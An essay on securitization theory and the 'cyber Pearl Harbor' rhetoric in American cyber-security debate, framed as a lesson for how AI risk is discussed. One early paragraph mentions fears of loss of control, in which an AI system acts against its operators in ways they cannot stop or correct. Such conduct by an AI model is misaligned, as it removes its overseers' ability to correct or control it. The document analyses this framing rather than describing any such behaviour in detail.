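# The hypersecuritization of cyberspace and what it suggests for the framing of AI risk

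## Securitization: how computer security became national security

In international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside the normal rules. Scholars have used the idea to study ethnic conflict, HIV/AIDS and human trafficking, and later computers. In the early 1990s, American experts began to warn that an attack on computer networks could gravely harm a whole country, and over the following decades military and intelligence agencies took a growing part in the response. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) applies the term hypersecuritization to the most extreme of these warnings, which describe instant, cascading disaster across many sectors, without any past event of that scale.

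Some researchers, officials and company heads now argue that frontier AI models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, could cause a catastrophe. One of their fears is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. A similar argument about cyber security took place some thirty years earlier, and there is now a long record of what followed.

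### What a security claim does

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, borrowed from the philosophy of language to treat "security" as a speech act, an utterance that is itself an action, as a promise is. A representative of the state who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver saw that this could be abused, because people in power can always use the label to gain control of an issue. He was also questioning the many scholars who wanted to widen the idea of security from armies to the environment, welfare and migration. They assumed that security exists before anyone speaks of it and that more of it is better.

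Three years later Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main text of what other scholars call the Copenhagen School. In their account, a securitizing actor, often a government but sometimes an agency or a body of experts, presents an issue as an existential threat to something, such as the state or the economy, which they call the referent object. The actor needs an audience to accept this claim. If the audience does, the actor can take exceptional measures, which break rules that the audience would otherwise have insisted on. Until then, the school calls the attempt a securitizing move.

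The run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how the parts of securitization work in practice. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, opens with the example of George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Tony Blair had a harder time in Britain, where he faced two audiences. The public withheld its moral support, but Parliament gave its formal approval, and Britain went to war.

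Iraq also shows that a security claim can succeed without a real threat behind it. The American public accepted the claim about the weapons, but nobody found the stockpiles after the invasion. A danger can also be real while warnings about it persuade no one. Securitization theory deals only with a claim's political effects. Hansen and Nissenbaum treat security as a political practice "rather than a material condition or a verifiable fact". Showing that a government securitized computer networks therefore doesn't establish whether an attacker could black out a city through them. That takes evidence about machines, attackers and past incidents. Calling a threat "securitized" doesn't mean that it is exaggerated, since it may be smaller than officials claim, just as large, or larger.

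Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a scale from non-politicized to securitized. A non-politicized issue is one that the state leaves alone and nobody debates. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so governments make decisions about it, spend money on it and face criticism for what they do. Officials deal with a securitized issue outside policy debate, quickly and in ways that may violate normal legal and social rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum found that almost no public issues are non-politicized in this sense, since states regulate nearly everything that counts as public. They redefined non-politicized issues as those which get little political or press attention and which officials settle by consensus and technical means. Computer security before the 1990s fits this definition rather well.

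The school prefers desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into open political debate. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called it "the optimal long-range option". Wæver's reason was that the word "security" carries military associations from its history. It leads people to think of a threat, a defence and a state to do the defending, and he doubted that this was an improvement for problems such as environmental damage. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, an online publisher on world politics, the 1998 book goes further and treats security in general "as a negative", arguing that issues reach the emergency stage because normal politics has failed to deal with them.

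This preference is a disputable political judgment. It assumes that ordinary debate, given the chance, will handle the problem in time. If the danger develops faster than debate can respond, emergency treatment could be the lesser evil, and the words "long-range" allow for that. Ending emergency treatment also does not always return an issue to ordinary debate. Hansen and Nissenbaum point out that if politicians hand an issue over to engineers as a purely technical matter, the public has no more say in it than before.

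The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Wæver's 1995 essay treats something as a security problem when elites declare it to be one, but the 1998 book adds that the audience must agree. *‘Securitization’ revisited* documents how little the founders said about who this audience is or how to tell whether it has agreed, and Wæver has conceded that "audience" needs a better definition. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argues that the framework is also too narrow, because it concentrates on the speech of dominant actors and on the moment when they intervene.

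Another group, the Paris School around Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, starts from the daily routines of security professionals rather than from speech. It argues that an agency can turn something into a security matter through its databases, watch lists and budgets before any minister speaks about it. This difference matters a lot in a field as secretive as cybersecurity, because a classified programme has no public speech to analyse.

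### Computers at Risk

In the autumn of 1988 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked for a study of the security and trustworthiness of the country's computers. The National Research Council, through which the US national academies advise the government on science, published the study as *Computers at Risk* in 1991. Sixteen people from industry and academia produced it, under David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hansen and Nissenbaum count it among the first texts, and perhaps the first, to use the term "cyber security".

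It defines security dryly, as "protection against unwanted disclosure, modification, or destruction of data" and the safeguarding of the systems themselves. The committee worried about bad design and accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

To engineers, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day vulnerability, or zero-day, is a software vulnerability unknown to those who could repair it. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over other people's computers. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a system so much traffic that its ordinary users cannot get through. A botnet is a set of computers that an attacker controls through malware, usually without their owners noticing, and often uses for denial-of-service attacks. Critical infrastructure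 means the systems, such as electricity, water, transport and banking, whose failure would disrupt a whole society.

The committee opened its overview in a far more urgent tone than its definition. "We are at risk," it wrote, warning that tomorrow's terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". As far as its members could tell, nobody had yet carried out a successful systematic attack on the country's critical computing systems, but they saw reason to believe that "our luck will soon run out". Hansen and Nissenbaum call this "securitizing prose", which typically predicts serious incidents soon unless someone acts and complains that the audience is too complacent to see the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Fears 'Major Computer Disaster'*, from December 1990, opened with the warnings that a thief can steal more with a computer than with a gun and that the country's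 luck might run out.

What the committee actually asked for was much less dramatic. The National Research Council recommended:

- a common set of principles for designing, using and managing secure systems
- products that leave the factory with their security features switched on
- a repository of data on incidents, with training to raise public awareness
- a review, and possibly a relaxation, of export controls on products using a standard method of encryption
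- a comprehensive programme of research
- a private, non-profit Information Security Foundation to do much of this work, preferably with a charter from Congress

These proposals follow from the committee's diagnosis, which was largely about markets and institutions. Most buyers could not judge how secure a product was, so sellers had little reason to improve it. A careless owner endangered everyone on the same network. The government's own work had served national security and concentrated on keeping data secret. It had paid little attention to keeping data accurate and systems available, which mattered more and more to commercial users, and it had severely underfunded its civilian side.

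By the Copenhagen School's test, this is not yet securitization, because nobody asked to break a rule. The committee used the language of danger to seek standards, funds and a new institution, which are ordinary requests for a politicized issue. An alarming text can therefore lead to civilian policy, and its tone is poor evidence of what its authors want done. The study had one large gap. Because the committee wanted to publish an unclassified report, it could go only so far into the tension between the federal government's aims of gathering intelligence and providing security.

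### From computer security to cyber security

Hansen and Nissenbaum describe cyber security as "computer security" plus "securitization". Most computer scientists talked about programs with few serious bugs and systems that outsiders would find hard to penetrate. The new term linked these technical concerns to the language of national security, which was possible because networks controlled physical systems. In 2003 the Bush administration's National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace listed electrical transformers, trains, pipeline pumps, chemical vats and radars among them. A network is unlikely to become a national concern on its own, but once its failure also means the failure of power, transport and payments, officials can speak of it as a matter of survival for the economy and the state.

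The board that oversaw the 1991 study also continued to complain about complacency. In 2002 it published a sequel, subtitled *Pay Now or Pay Later*, and protested that security practice had barely changed.

Hansen and Nissenbaum conclude that officials had by then successfully securitized cyber security. They cite President Clinton's commission on critical infrastructure protection (1996), cyber security's prominence in the Department of Homeland Security, the 2003 strategy and the NATO-backed cyber defence centre that opened in Estonia in 2008. But such commissions, strategies and research centres show only that an issue has priority and a budget, not that an audience tolerates broken rules, as the 1998 definition requires. Some later definitions are less strict. Balzacq, whom *‘Securitization’ revisited* quotes, requires only that the audience come to see a threat as grave enough to need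 an immediate, tailored policy response, and he drops the distinction between normal and exceptional politics. By that standard, cyber security probably qualified by 2003. Testing the stricter definition means looking at what intelligence agencies and armed forces did rather than at strategy papers.

### Is cyber a sector of its own?

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde divided security into five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. Each sector is a lens for analysis, with its own typical threats, referent objects and forms of argument. Buzan and his colleagues classed the Pentagon's warnings about the catastrophic effects of hacking on critical infrastructure as an attempt at securitization, but one that needed no sector of its own because it had "no cascading effects on other security issues". They seem to have meant a political cascade, in which one security issue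 draws in others, rather than a chain of physical breakdowns.

A decade later, Hansen and Nissenbaum thought the political cascade was obvious. Armed forces had come to depend on digital technology. China, Singapore and Myanmar justified controls on internet access by citing national culture and the security of the regime. In the West, businesses that wanted smooth online transactions, citizens who wanted privacy and governments that wanted surveillance all argued in the name of security. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore treated cyber security as a distinct sector. They argued that it is distinguished by how speakers link referent objects, so that "the network" and "the individual" gain importance from their connection to the state, society and the economy. They also identified three prominent forms of argument: hypersecuritization, everyday security practices (linking ordinary people's experience,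 such as card fraud, to the security of the whole network) and technification (presenting an issue as one for technical experts and therefore as politically neutral). They acknowledged that all three occur elsewhere, but argued that the interplay between them is distinctive to cyber security.

Olteanu (2024), in *The Copenhagen School’s widening security theory in relation to cybersecurity*, accepts that states have securitized cyber but argues that it is not a sector of its own. He points out that states have also securitized terrorism, which has its own strategies and institutions, including a European Counter Terrorism Centre, yet nobody treats it as a sector. In his view, a sector needs its own referent objects, securitizing actors and functional actors, who influence events in the sector without filling either of the other roles. He finds that the candidates for cyber already belong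 to other sectors. Classified networks fall under military and political security, and online banking falls under economic security. The securitizing actors are governments, banks and parties speaking for things they already spoke for. He also finds that the theory fits the technology poorly, because much cyber insecurity comes from inside an organisation, through outdated software or staff mistakes, which are hard to present as an outside enemy.

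The comparison with terrorism rules out any argument from institutions alone. Olteanu's search for unique referent objects is a weaker objection, because Hansen and Nissenbaum said that cyber talk connects the objects, not that they were unique. The list of sectors was also never closed. Wæver himself and Carsten Bagge Laustsen argued in 2000 for treating religion as another sector. Buzan told an interviewer in 2018 that there was "absolutely nothing set in stone about sectors", and acknowledged that one could argue the cyber question either way.

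The choice affects how to examine a warning. If cyber is only a new way to attack the old sectors, then a claim about a hacked power grid raises the same questions as any other claim about the power supply: how long the lights would stay off, who could do it, and what backup exists. A claim about a hacked bank needs separate evidence. If cyber is a sector of its own, what most needs explaining is how speakers join these separate harms into a single catastrophe.

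## Hypersecuritization and the cyber Pearl Harbor

Speakers usually link a blackout, a bank failure and a train crash into one catastrophe by saying that the first sets off the others within minutes. Hansen and Nissenbaum treat such scenarios as the core of hypersecuritization, a term Buzan introduced in 2004 for "a tendency both to exaggerate threats and to resort to excessive countermeasures".

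Hansen and Nissenbaum removed "exaggerated" from the definition of hypersecuritization. Calling a threat exaggerated implies knowing its true size, which securitization theorists don't claim to know. Hansen and Nissenbaum also thought that people call a warning exaggerated when it has failed to persuade them, so the word describes their reaction more than the warning. This link between exaggeration and failure to persuade is doubtful, because most Americans accepted the claim about Iraqi weapons even though it was exaggerated.

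In Buzan's sense, saying that someone has hypersecuritized an issue accuses them of exaggerating the threat and responding excessively, so the accuser needs evidence about both. The revised sense describes only what a warning looks like, and a true warning can fit the description. Because the revision also leaves out countermeasures, a speaker can hypersecuritize computer networks while asking only for a training budget.

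The revised concept has four criteria:

- The scenario covers many sectors at once, such as finance, transport and the armed forces.
- It happens almost instantly.
- Its effects interlock, so that damage to the network spreads to everything that depends on the network.
- No disaster of that size has ever happened.

*Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) describes a scenario that meets all four. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and his co-author Robert Knake imagined a cyberattack that disables or destroys all American infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands of people. An attack that fast would leave no time for political debate, so anyone who accepts the scenario has a reason to approve the countermeasures in advance.

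### Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

Warnings about nuclear war come closest to meeting the same criteria. A large exchange would hit every sector within hours, and it has never happened. But Hansen and Nissenbaum point out that Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave people a basis for comparison. Planners could use what one bomb did to one city to estimate roughly what a thousand would do. Nobody could make that estimate for computer attacks, because no comparable attack had happened. Some officials have since rejected the nuclear comparison altogether. "There are no mushroom clouds in cyber war," said Mieke Eoyang, then a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, as quoted by the defence policy website War on the Rocks.

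Climate change resembles the cyber scenarios in scope, since speakers present the whole planet as the thing at stake. Hansen and Nissenbaum also liken the two in irreversibility, because neither an extinct species nor a lost digital system can be fully restored. This overstates the permanence of digital losses, since the owner of a computer system can keep backups. The differences are larger than the similarities. Environmental damage usually builds up slowly until it reaches some threshold, which leaves time for politics. Campaigners can also show photographs of melting ice and dead forests, while a network failure is hard to photograph.

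Hansen and Nissenbaum discuss pandemics only in a footnote, where they accept that a pandemic can move as fast as a cyber disaster but judge it easier to confine to one part of the world. Covid-19 undercut that judgment when it reached nearly every country within months and closed schools, borders and businesses. Pandemics still fail the test because they have many precedents, including the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people.

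So the lack of a precedent, together with the speed, is the main thing that sets cyber apart. None of the four criteria refers to computers, and a warning about another technology could also meet them.

Hansen and Nissenbaum found that the lack of a precedent can be used to argue for or against the warning. A sceptic can say the warning is overblown because nothing of the kind has ever happened. A believer can answer that nobody can prove such a disaster impossible, and that the loss would be so great that even a small chance of it deserves attention. Both accept that there is no precedent, so repeating this doesn't settle the dispute. Evidence about each step in the feared disaster would be more useful. Researchers can find out whether intruders can reach a power station's controls, how long engineers would need to restart the station, and whether nearby hospitals have generators.

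### From Schwartau to Panetta

American speakers filled the gap with a precedent from conventional war. On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, without warning. The attack killed about 2,400 people and brought the United States into the Second World War.

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, used the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" at a House subcommittee hearing in June 1991 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Computer security*, 1991). Straub's *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2021) lists three other people with some claim to have developed the term, including John Hamre, a deputy secretary of defense in the Clinton administration.

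By 1995 the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" was in the trade press. Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet includes one from Ronald Gove of the defence contractor Science Applications International. He believed that the United States was facing an electronic Pearl Harbor, and that an attacker needed only a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience.

In 1996 RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, ran an exercise called "The Day After… in Cyberspace II". Hansen and Nissenbaum list its incidents as unspecified Russians looting American and European banks, viruses causing plane and train crashes, power failures at airbases, faulty cash machines and news broadcasts, and manipulation of the stock market. They take this mix to show how easily talk about cybersecurity crosses the lines between private and public, and between economic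 and military security. The list should not be treated as a forecast, though, because the organisers needed to give the players a crisis to respond to.

Official bodies adopted the image in the same year. The Independent reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had warned of a possible "electronic Pearl Harbor". It also quoted Tom Marsh, the retired Air Force general in charge of President Clinton's commission on critical infrastructure, who said that even amateurs had the tools to get into systems and cause trouble. The newspaper's example was a 16-year-old Londoner who had broken into an American defence computer system two years earlier and briefly panicked the intelligence agencies. His break-in was good evidence that the system was badly protected, but not that someone like him could bring down a country.

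In June 1998 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators that information warfare could deal a "crippling blow" to national security. *Cyber Attack* (1998), the Senate's summary of the hearing, lists possible attackers ranging from foreign armed forces and terrorists to industrial competitors and disgruntled employees. These groups have very different abilities and reasons to want a blackout. Such a long list makes the danger sound greater, but it also makes the danger harder to check.

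There were sceptics from early on. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1998, George Smith called the government's evidence shaky and observed that the menacing scenarios had not happened. He compared many cyber threats to ghost stories. Straub replies that several of the things Smith thought unlikely or harmless have since happened, such as data thefts affecting millions of people. That is a fair point against Smith's general dismissal, but a stolen database falls far short of the nationwide blackout he was mocking.

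Leon Panetta made the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" famous. At his confirmation hearing as Secretary of Defense in 2011, according to the North Carolina Journal of Law & Technology, he said that the next Pearl Harbor could well be a cyberattack on the power grid and on security and financial systems. He expanded on the warning in a speech to business executives in New York on 11 October 2012. Straub quotes him as saying that a "cyber Pearl Harbor" would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life" and would "paralyze and shock the nation".

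As evidence, Panetta said that intruders had gained access to the control systems of American infrastructure, and that a virus called Shamoon had recently made more than 30,000 computers useless at the Saudi state oil company. Both incidents were serious, but neither involved a death. He then described a worst case in which attackers would strike several kinds of infrastructure at once, in combination with a physical attack on the country. People who quote the speech often leave out the physical attack, which changes the claim considerably, because a physical attack can kill people and destroy buildings without any help from computers. Panetta also gave no probability for this scenario.

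He wanted Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, a bill to help companies and the government share information about threats and to set basic security standards for critical infrastructure. This request was ordinary politics, much like the proposals of 1991. But he also said that better defences would not be enough, and that the armed forces needed the option to act first, on the president's orders, if they detected an imminent attack that would kill Americans or do major physical damage. Such a decision would be made quickly and in secret, without prior public debate, and so comes much closer to what the Copenhagen School means by an exceptional measure.

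### Lawson and Middleton's study of the phrase

The fullest history of the phrase is *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), by Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, communication scholars at the University of Utah. It traces the phrase's use in American public debate from 1991 until just before the Russian operations against the 2016 presidential election. Lawson and Middleton combined content analysis, which sorts texts systematically by what they contain, with rhetorical analysis, a close reading of how speakers try to persuade.

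They found that the phrase had kept largely the same meaning for twenty-five years, that of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure with catastrophic physical results. Government officials did most to spread the fear, and news media passed on their claims uncritically. The officials were often vague about who might attack and often offered no evidence. In an article about the study for C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, they added that officials had kept using the framing despite criticism from academic and industry experts.

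The study collected uses of "cyber Pearl Harbor", and a collection like that will mostly contain predictions of something like Pearl Harbor. Officials who spent those years worrying about stolen blueprints had no reason to use the phrase, so the study cannot show how much of official thinking was about such a catastrophe.

Conway (2008), in *Media, Fear and the Hyperreal*, gives the press a bigger part than Lawson and Middleton do. She argues that American media helped create the image of the cyberterrorist, rather than just passing on what officials told them. She cites a 1998 Wired story by the cyberwar theorist John Arquilla in which power failures lead to traffic deaths and a chemical plant explodes. A Fox television documentary the following year added nuclear meltdowns. In June 2001 USA Today suggested that an enemy might black out Chicago with a worm and open the floodgates of the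 Hoover Dam with a logic bomb, hidden code that does its damage at a set moment. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since officials lent the phrase their authority while journalists and outside experts wrote many of the detailed plots.

The attackers differed from plot to plot. Arquilla's was a coalition of states helped by a drug cartel, Fox's was a little-known country, and in a mass-market book of 2003 it was al-Qaida. Lawson found similar shifts in the wider policy debate, where the main suspect changed from terrorists to states in the early days of the Bush administration, back to terrorists after 11 September 2001, and to states again before the invasion of Iraq. The predicted disaster stayed much the same. If the warnings had followed evidence about particular attackers, one would expect the predicted attack to change with the suspect, since a drug cartel and a foreign army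 have different goals.

Straub disputes that the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" has had a stable meaning. He cites writers who use it for complacency or for undefended infrastructure, and notes that the director of the National Security Agency applied it to the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which North Korea wanted to stop from distributing a film. Clarke has spoken of "daily digital Pearl Harbors". Straub proposes splitting the analogy into three parts: the attacker's goal of breaking the enemy's will to fight, the large-scale surprise event, and its effect in rousing the public.

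A handful of exceptions does not refute the claim that the meaning was "largely" stable, and Straub gives no count of his own. But his examples reveal a different problem. If the theft of a film studio's data can be a Pearl Harbor, the prophecy has already come true, and no future event can show it to be wrong. Lawson similarly cites Amit Yoran, who had led the Department of Homeland Security's cyber division, as saying that a "cyber-9/11" had already happened, so slowly that nobody saw it. Hypersecuritization requires an instant disaster, so officials would need to make a separate case for one too slow to notice.

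The historical Pearl Harbor was not much like the scenarios either. It was an attack on a military base, and the damage did not spread to banks and railways. Straub cites the political scientist John Mueller, who considers it militarily more an inconvenience than a disaster because most of the damaged ships and aircraft were nearly obsolete or soon repaired. Another scholar, James Wirtz, stresses that American commanders ignored warnings because they trusted that superior forces would deter Japan. Brandon Valeriano, writing after Russian spies broke into US government networks through SolarWinds software, also takes the intelligence failure as the main lesson. On his reading, the analogy is a reason to keep spies out of networks rather than to prepare for a sudden blackout.

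### Did the image mislead the United States before 2016?

In 2016 Russian intelligence officers broke into the email accounts of the Democratic Party and of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman and had the contents published. The operation caused no physical damage. Lawson and Middleton argue in C4ISRNET that constant worry about doomsday had made it harder to see threats of this kind. They quote James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who said the country had built "a cyber Maginot Line" by concentrating on infrastructure. The Maginot Line was a chain of French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

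Lewis had doubted the image for years. OODA Loop reported that at a conference in the 2000s, he recalled first seeing the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995. He counted more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since then, but no comparable headlines about cyberterrorism.

The charge has some merit. The federal government classed film studios as critical infrastructure, as part of commercial facilities, before it gave election systems that status in January 2017. The new category covered voting machines and voter rolls, and would not have protected a campaign chairman's email. The Pearl Harbor image had also entered military thinking. US Cyber Command sponsored a collection of historical analogies by Goldman and Arquilla whose first chapter after the introduction is Wirtz's "The Cyber Pearl Harbor". But Wirtz was concerned with a weaker country that disables American forces by computer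 while its own army seizes what it wants. Studying that specific military problem hardly amounts to obsession with the collapse of civil society.

The claim is much harder to sustain for the agencies that might have stopped the Russians. The FBI telephoned the Democratic National Committee about an intrusion in September 2015, but the party's technical contractor was slow to believe the caller. The Obama administration later hesitated to speak out, partly because it feared looking partisan. Neither mistake came from a preoccupation with attacks on the power grid. Lawson himself had noted in 2011 that recent government strategy papers were mainly about foreign states stealing trade secrets and government information, so officials already recognized hackers who steal documents as a threat, but they had no plan for a state that publishes them. The Pearl Harbor image probably narrowed public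 debate, but little evidence shows that it caused the failure of 2016.

The most senior dissenter was James Clapper, the director of national intelligence. He told Congress in 2015 that his agencies did not expect a "cyber Armageddon" that would disable the country's whole infrastructure. They expected a steady run of low to moderate attacks from many sources, with harm that would add up over time. Because Clapper led the intelligence community, his testimony is strong evidence that the catastrophic scenario was not the settled view inside the government. Lawson and Middleton write in C4ISRNET that the election proved him right. He was right that no Armageddon was coming, but predicting many smaller attacks is different from predicting election interference, and dropping the Pearl Harbor image would not by itself have led anyone to look at party email.

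### Lawson's case against cyber-doom scenarios

Eight years before the study of the phrase, Lawson had criticised all "cyber-doom scenarios", a term he took from the political scientist Myriam Dunn Cavelty. He granted for the sake of argument that a cyberattack alone could cause mass disruption of infrastructure, which most sceptics contest, and asked whether economic, social or civilizational collapse would follow.

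Lawson places the scenarios in a long history of fears about technology out of control. In the early twentieth century, Americans worried that "wire devils" might use the telegraph to crash the national economy. Early theories of air power are a closer parallel. In 1925 the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that a modern state was so complex and interdependent that a sudden attack from the air could overwhelm it, and American officers taught pilots much the same about industry. They expected bombing to cause panic and paralysis almost at once. Lawson points out that bombing never brought the quick victories they expected. He concludes from the history of war and the sociology of disasters that modern societies are far more resilient than the scenarios imply.

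This argument works well against predictions of collapse but poorly against predictions of large losses. Strategic bombing failed to paralyse Britain or Germany, but it killed hundreds of thousands of people. Within twenty years of Liddell Hart's book, a single aircraft could destroy a city. The theorists were wrong about timing and about how civilians behave under attack, but the weapon kept improving. Most of Lawson's argument does not count against a cyber scenario with several thousand deaths and a long blackout but no panic in the streets.

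His policy objection does not depend on how large the losses would be. He argues that constant warnings of doom push governments towards control, centralization and a larger role for the military, when they would do better to help communities and companies recover by themselves. The later journal version of *Beyond Cyber-Doom* goes further and calls the favoured policies dangerous as well as counter-productive. By this reasoning, if ordinary people cope well in disasters, a government should spend on spare equipment and local repair crews before it spends on a cyber command. A country might reasonably want both, since repair crews do not deter further attacks.

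### The case for vivid warnings

Critics of the cyber Pearl Harbor image accept part of the case for it. Lawson and Middleton said in C4ISRNET that the security of critical infrastructure is a real concern and an important priority. The CyberWire's *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor* (2021) questions whether the metaphor is still useful but describes the story as plausible for the 1990s, when engineers had designed industrial control systems with little thought for security. Attackers have since caused two blackouts in Ukraine. Perkovich and Levite's collection of historical analogies, *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), includes a chapter whose title says that a digital Pearl Harbor "makes sense" and is possible.

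Defenders of such warnings can add that the board behind *Computers at Risk* complained in 2002 that expert reports alone had changed little. In 1998 the computer scientist Peter Neumann told senators that massive coordinated attacks on infrastructure were possible, but that it might take "a Chernobyl-scale event" to make people pay attention. According to a statement in the U.S. Senate's hearing record, the country could not wait for an electronic Pearl Harbor before recognising the problem. If the choice really is between a frightening story now and a real disaster later, the story does much less harm.

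Congress's record offers some evidence, alongside the psychology of fear, of how well such stories move an audience. Lawson accepts that the tactic seemed to have worked by 2011, when the White House had a cybersecurity "czar", the armed forces had Cyber Command, and Congress was considering several bills. But the first two came from the executive branch and needed no new law. Panetta's speech is a better test of the claim about legislators because he asked them to pass a particular bill. The Senate had blocked that bill, the Cybersecurity Act, in August 2012, two months before he spoke, and blocked it again in November. Many senators and business groups objected to its security standards, and warnings of paralysed cities did not change their minds about regulation.

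In December 2015 Congress did pass a law on sharing information about cyber threats, but without the standards. By then, hackers whom American officials linked to China had stolen the records of some 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The theft killed nobody and broke no machinery, but unlike the cyber Pearl Harbor, it had happened, and some of the victims worked in Congress.

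## Everyday security practices and technification

Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that governments and companies draw on ordinary people's experiences, such as finding a false charge on a bank card, when they talk about cyber security. Far more people have had that experience than have lived through a national blackout. In these everyday security practices, speakers aim to get people to help protect the network and to make disaster scenarios more believable. The Paris School also writes about "everyday" practices, but it means the routines of security professionals.

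Everyday experience can make a disaster scenario more credible. Hansen and Nissenbaum point out that the 1996 RAND exercise, in which Russians loot Western banks, seems more plausible to someone whose own credit card a thief has used. Cold War officials had no comparable experience to draw on, because a nuclear war would have wiped out everyday life. Even people who don't own a computer depend on computers. In June 2007, some 20,000 Danes went without their medication because a server broke down at the agency that passes prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies.

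But nobody attacked the Danish server, and card fraud is poor evidence that a catastrophe is coming, because a thief who wants money needs the banks and the power supply to keep working. Widespread fraud shows that many people can get into badly protected systems, but not that any of them could reach the controls of a power station or would want to.

### The user as partner, liability and threat

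The Bush administration's 2003 National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace treated users as the government's partners. It said that each American who depends on cyberspace "must secure the part that they own or for which they are responsible". In return, it said, the federal government should not intrude into homes, small businesses or universities to make their networks secure. It also called the private sector generally the best equipped to respond to new threats. Hansen and Nissenbaum read this approach as a way to spread the cost and the political burden while answering critics who worried about privacy.

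Security campaigns also present the user as a liability. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ran a website called OnGuard Online with partners that included the Department of Homeland Security and the National Consumers League. It warned people who shared files that they might break copyright law, download a virus, let an intruder in or receive pornography labeled as something else. The warnings group harm to the user, to copyright owners and to the network under the heading of staying safe. Hansen and Nissenbaum suspect that such broad and respectable backing makes a campaign like this hard to oppose.

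A careless user becomes a threat when an attacker adds the user's computer to a botnet and uses it to attack other people. For Hansen and Nissenbaum, this makes careless behaviour a matter of national security rather than consumer trust. Medical words such as "virus" and "infected" reinforce this view by suggesting that one person's bad habits endanger everyone's health. FBI officials even proposed that computer owners should need a licence, as drivers do. Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that the user can easily slide "from helpless to careless to dangerous". But officials and companies can't push this message too far, since neither wants to frighten the public into staying offline.

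Botnets harm third parties, so it is reasonable to ask computer owners to take some care. Most of these requests are also ordinary politics. Telling people to install updates breaks no rule, although requiring a licence to own a computer would come closer to an exceptional measure.

Appeals to the user take attention away from the manufacturer. Most buyers cannot judge how secure a product is, as the National Research Council had found, so a government that tells each citizen to secure his or her own part puts the work on the people least able to do it. Renaud and Dupuis (2019), in *Cyber Security Fear Appeals*, recall that one of the first papers on the human side of computer security, Adams and Sasse's *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), made a similar complaint about employers. Organisations blamed people for behaving insecurely without asking whether their own demands were reasonable.

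### Do frightening messages work?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to scare people into taking a recommended action. Lawson traces the use of doom scenarios partly to advocates' frustration at being ignored, and to their belief that exaggeration and fear persuade better than rational discussion of strategy. In a later book chapter, he adds that the United States has a long tradition of treating fear as a powerful means of persuasion. Some research examines whether this belief is right, but there is less of it than the confidence of people who use fear appeals would suggest.

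In 2013 the National Geographic Channel broadcast *American Blackout*, a docudrama in which a cyberattack cuts off power across the United States and chaos follows. Lawson and colleagues analysed viewers' real-time reactions on Twitter and published the results in 2016. GrECo's *Does Fear Work?*, an article on security awareness, cites the study to show how fear can backfire, but also reports that some viewers expressed heightened concern and urgency. Such tweets capture spontaneous reactions, which a questionnaire cannot easily do. But they come only from people who chose to watch the programme and tweet about it, and a tweet expressing worry doesn't show that the viewer acted on it.

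Gomez and Villar (2018), in *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread*, ran two experiments with university students recruited online. They asked each student to play an appointed official in an imaginary country and to read one of four versions of a short text. The versions differed in whether a cyber operation had harmed power generation in the imaginary country, in a very similar foreign country, in both or in neither. The students then rated how threatening cyberspace was on a ten-point scale, on which Gomez and Villar treated five as neutral.

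The first experiment used students from outside computer science. After removing inattentive participants and balancing the groups, Gomez and Villar analysed 120 people, 30 for each version. The average rating was 5.5, which is hardly dread. But the versions differed:

- Students who read of no harm gave an average of about 4.2.
- Those who read only of harm abroad gave 5.7.
- Those who read of harm both abroad and at home gave 6.7.

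Students who had said beforehand that they distrusted cyberspace also rated the threat 1.27 points higher than those who trusted it. This fits the idea that people judge a disaster story partly by their existing attitudes.

Reading only of harm at home did not raise the students' ratings significantly above those of students who read of no harm. The text had mentioned that criminals occasionally target individuals and small firms for money, and Gomez and Villar suggest that the students may therefore have seen the attack on the power plant as another crime of this kind. If so, familiar crime can make a serious attack seem routine, which is the opposite of what Hansen and Nissenbaum expected. Gomez and Villar did not test this explanation, but leaving out the sentence about criminals would be an easy way to do so.

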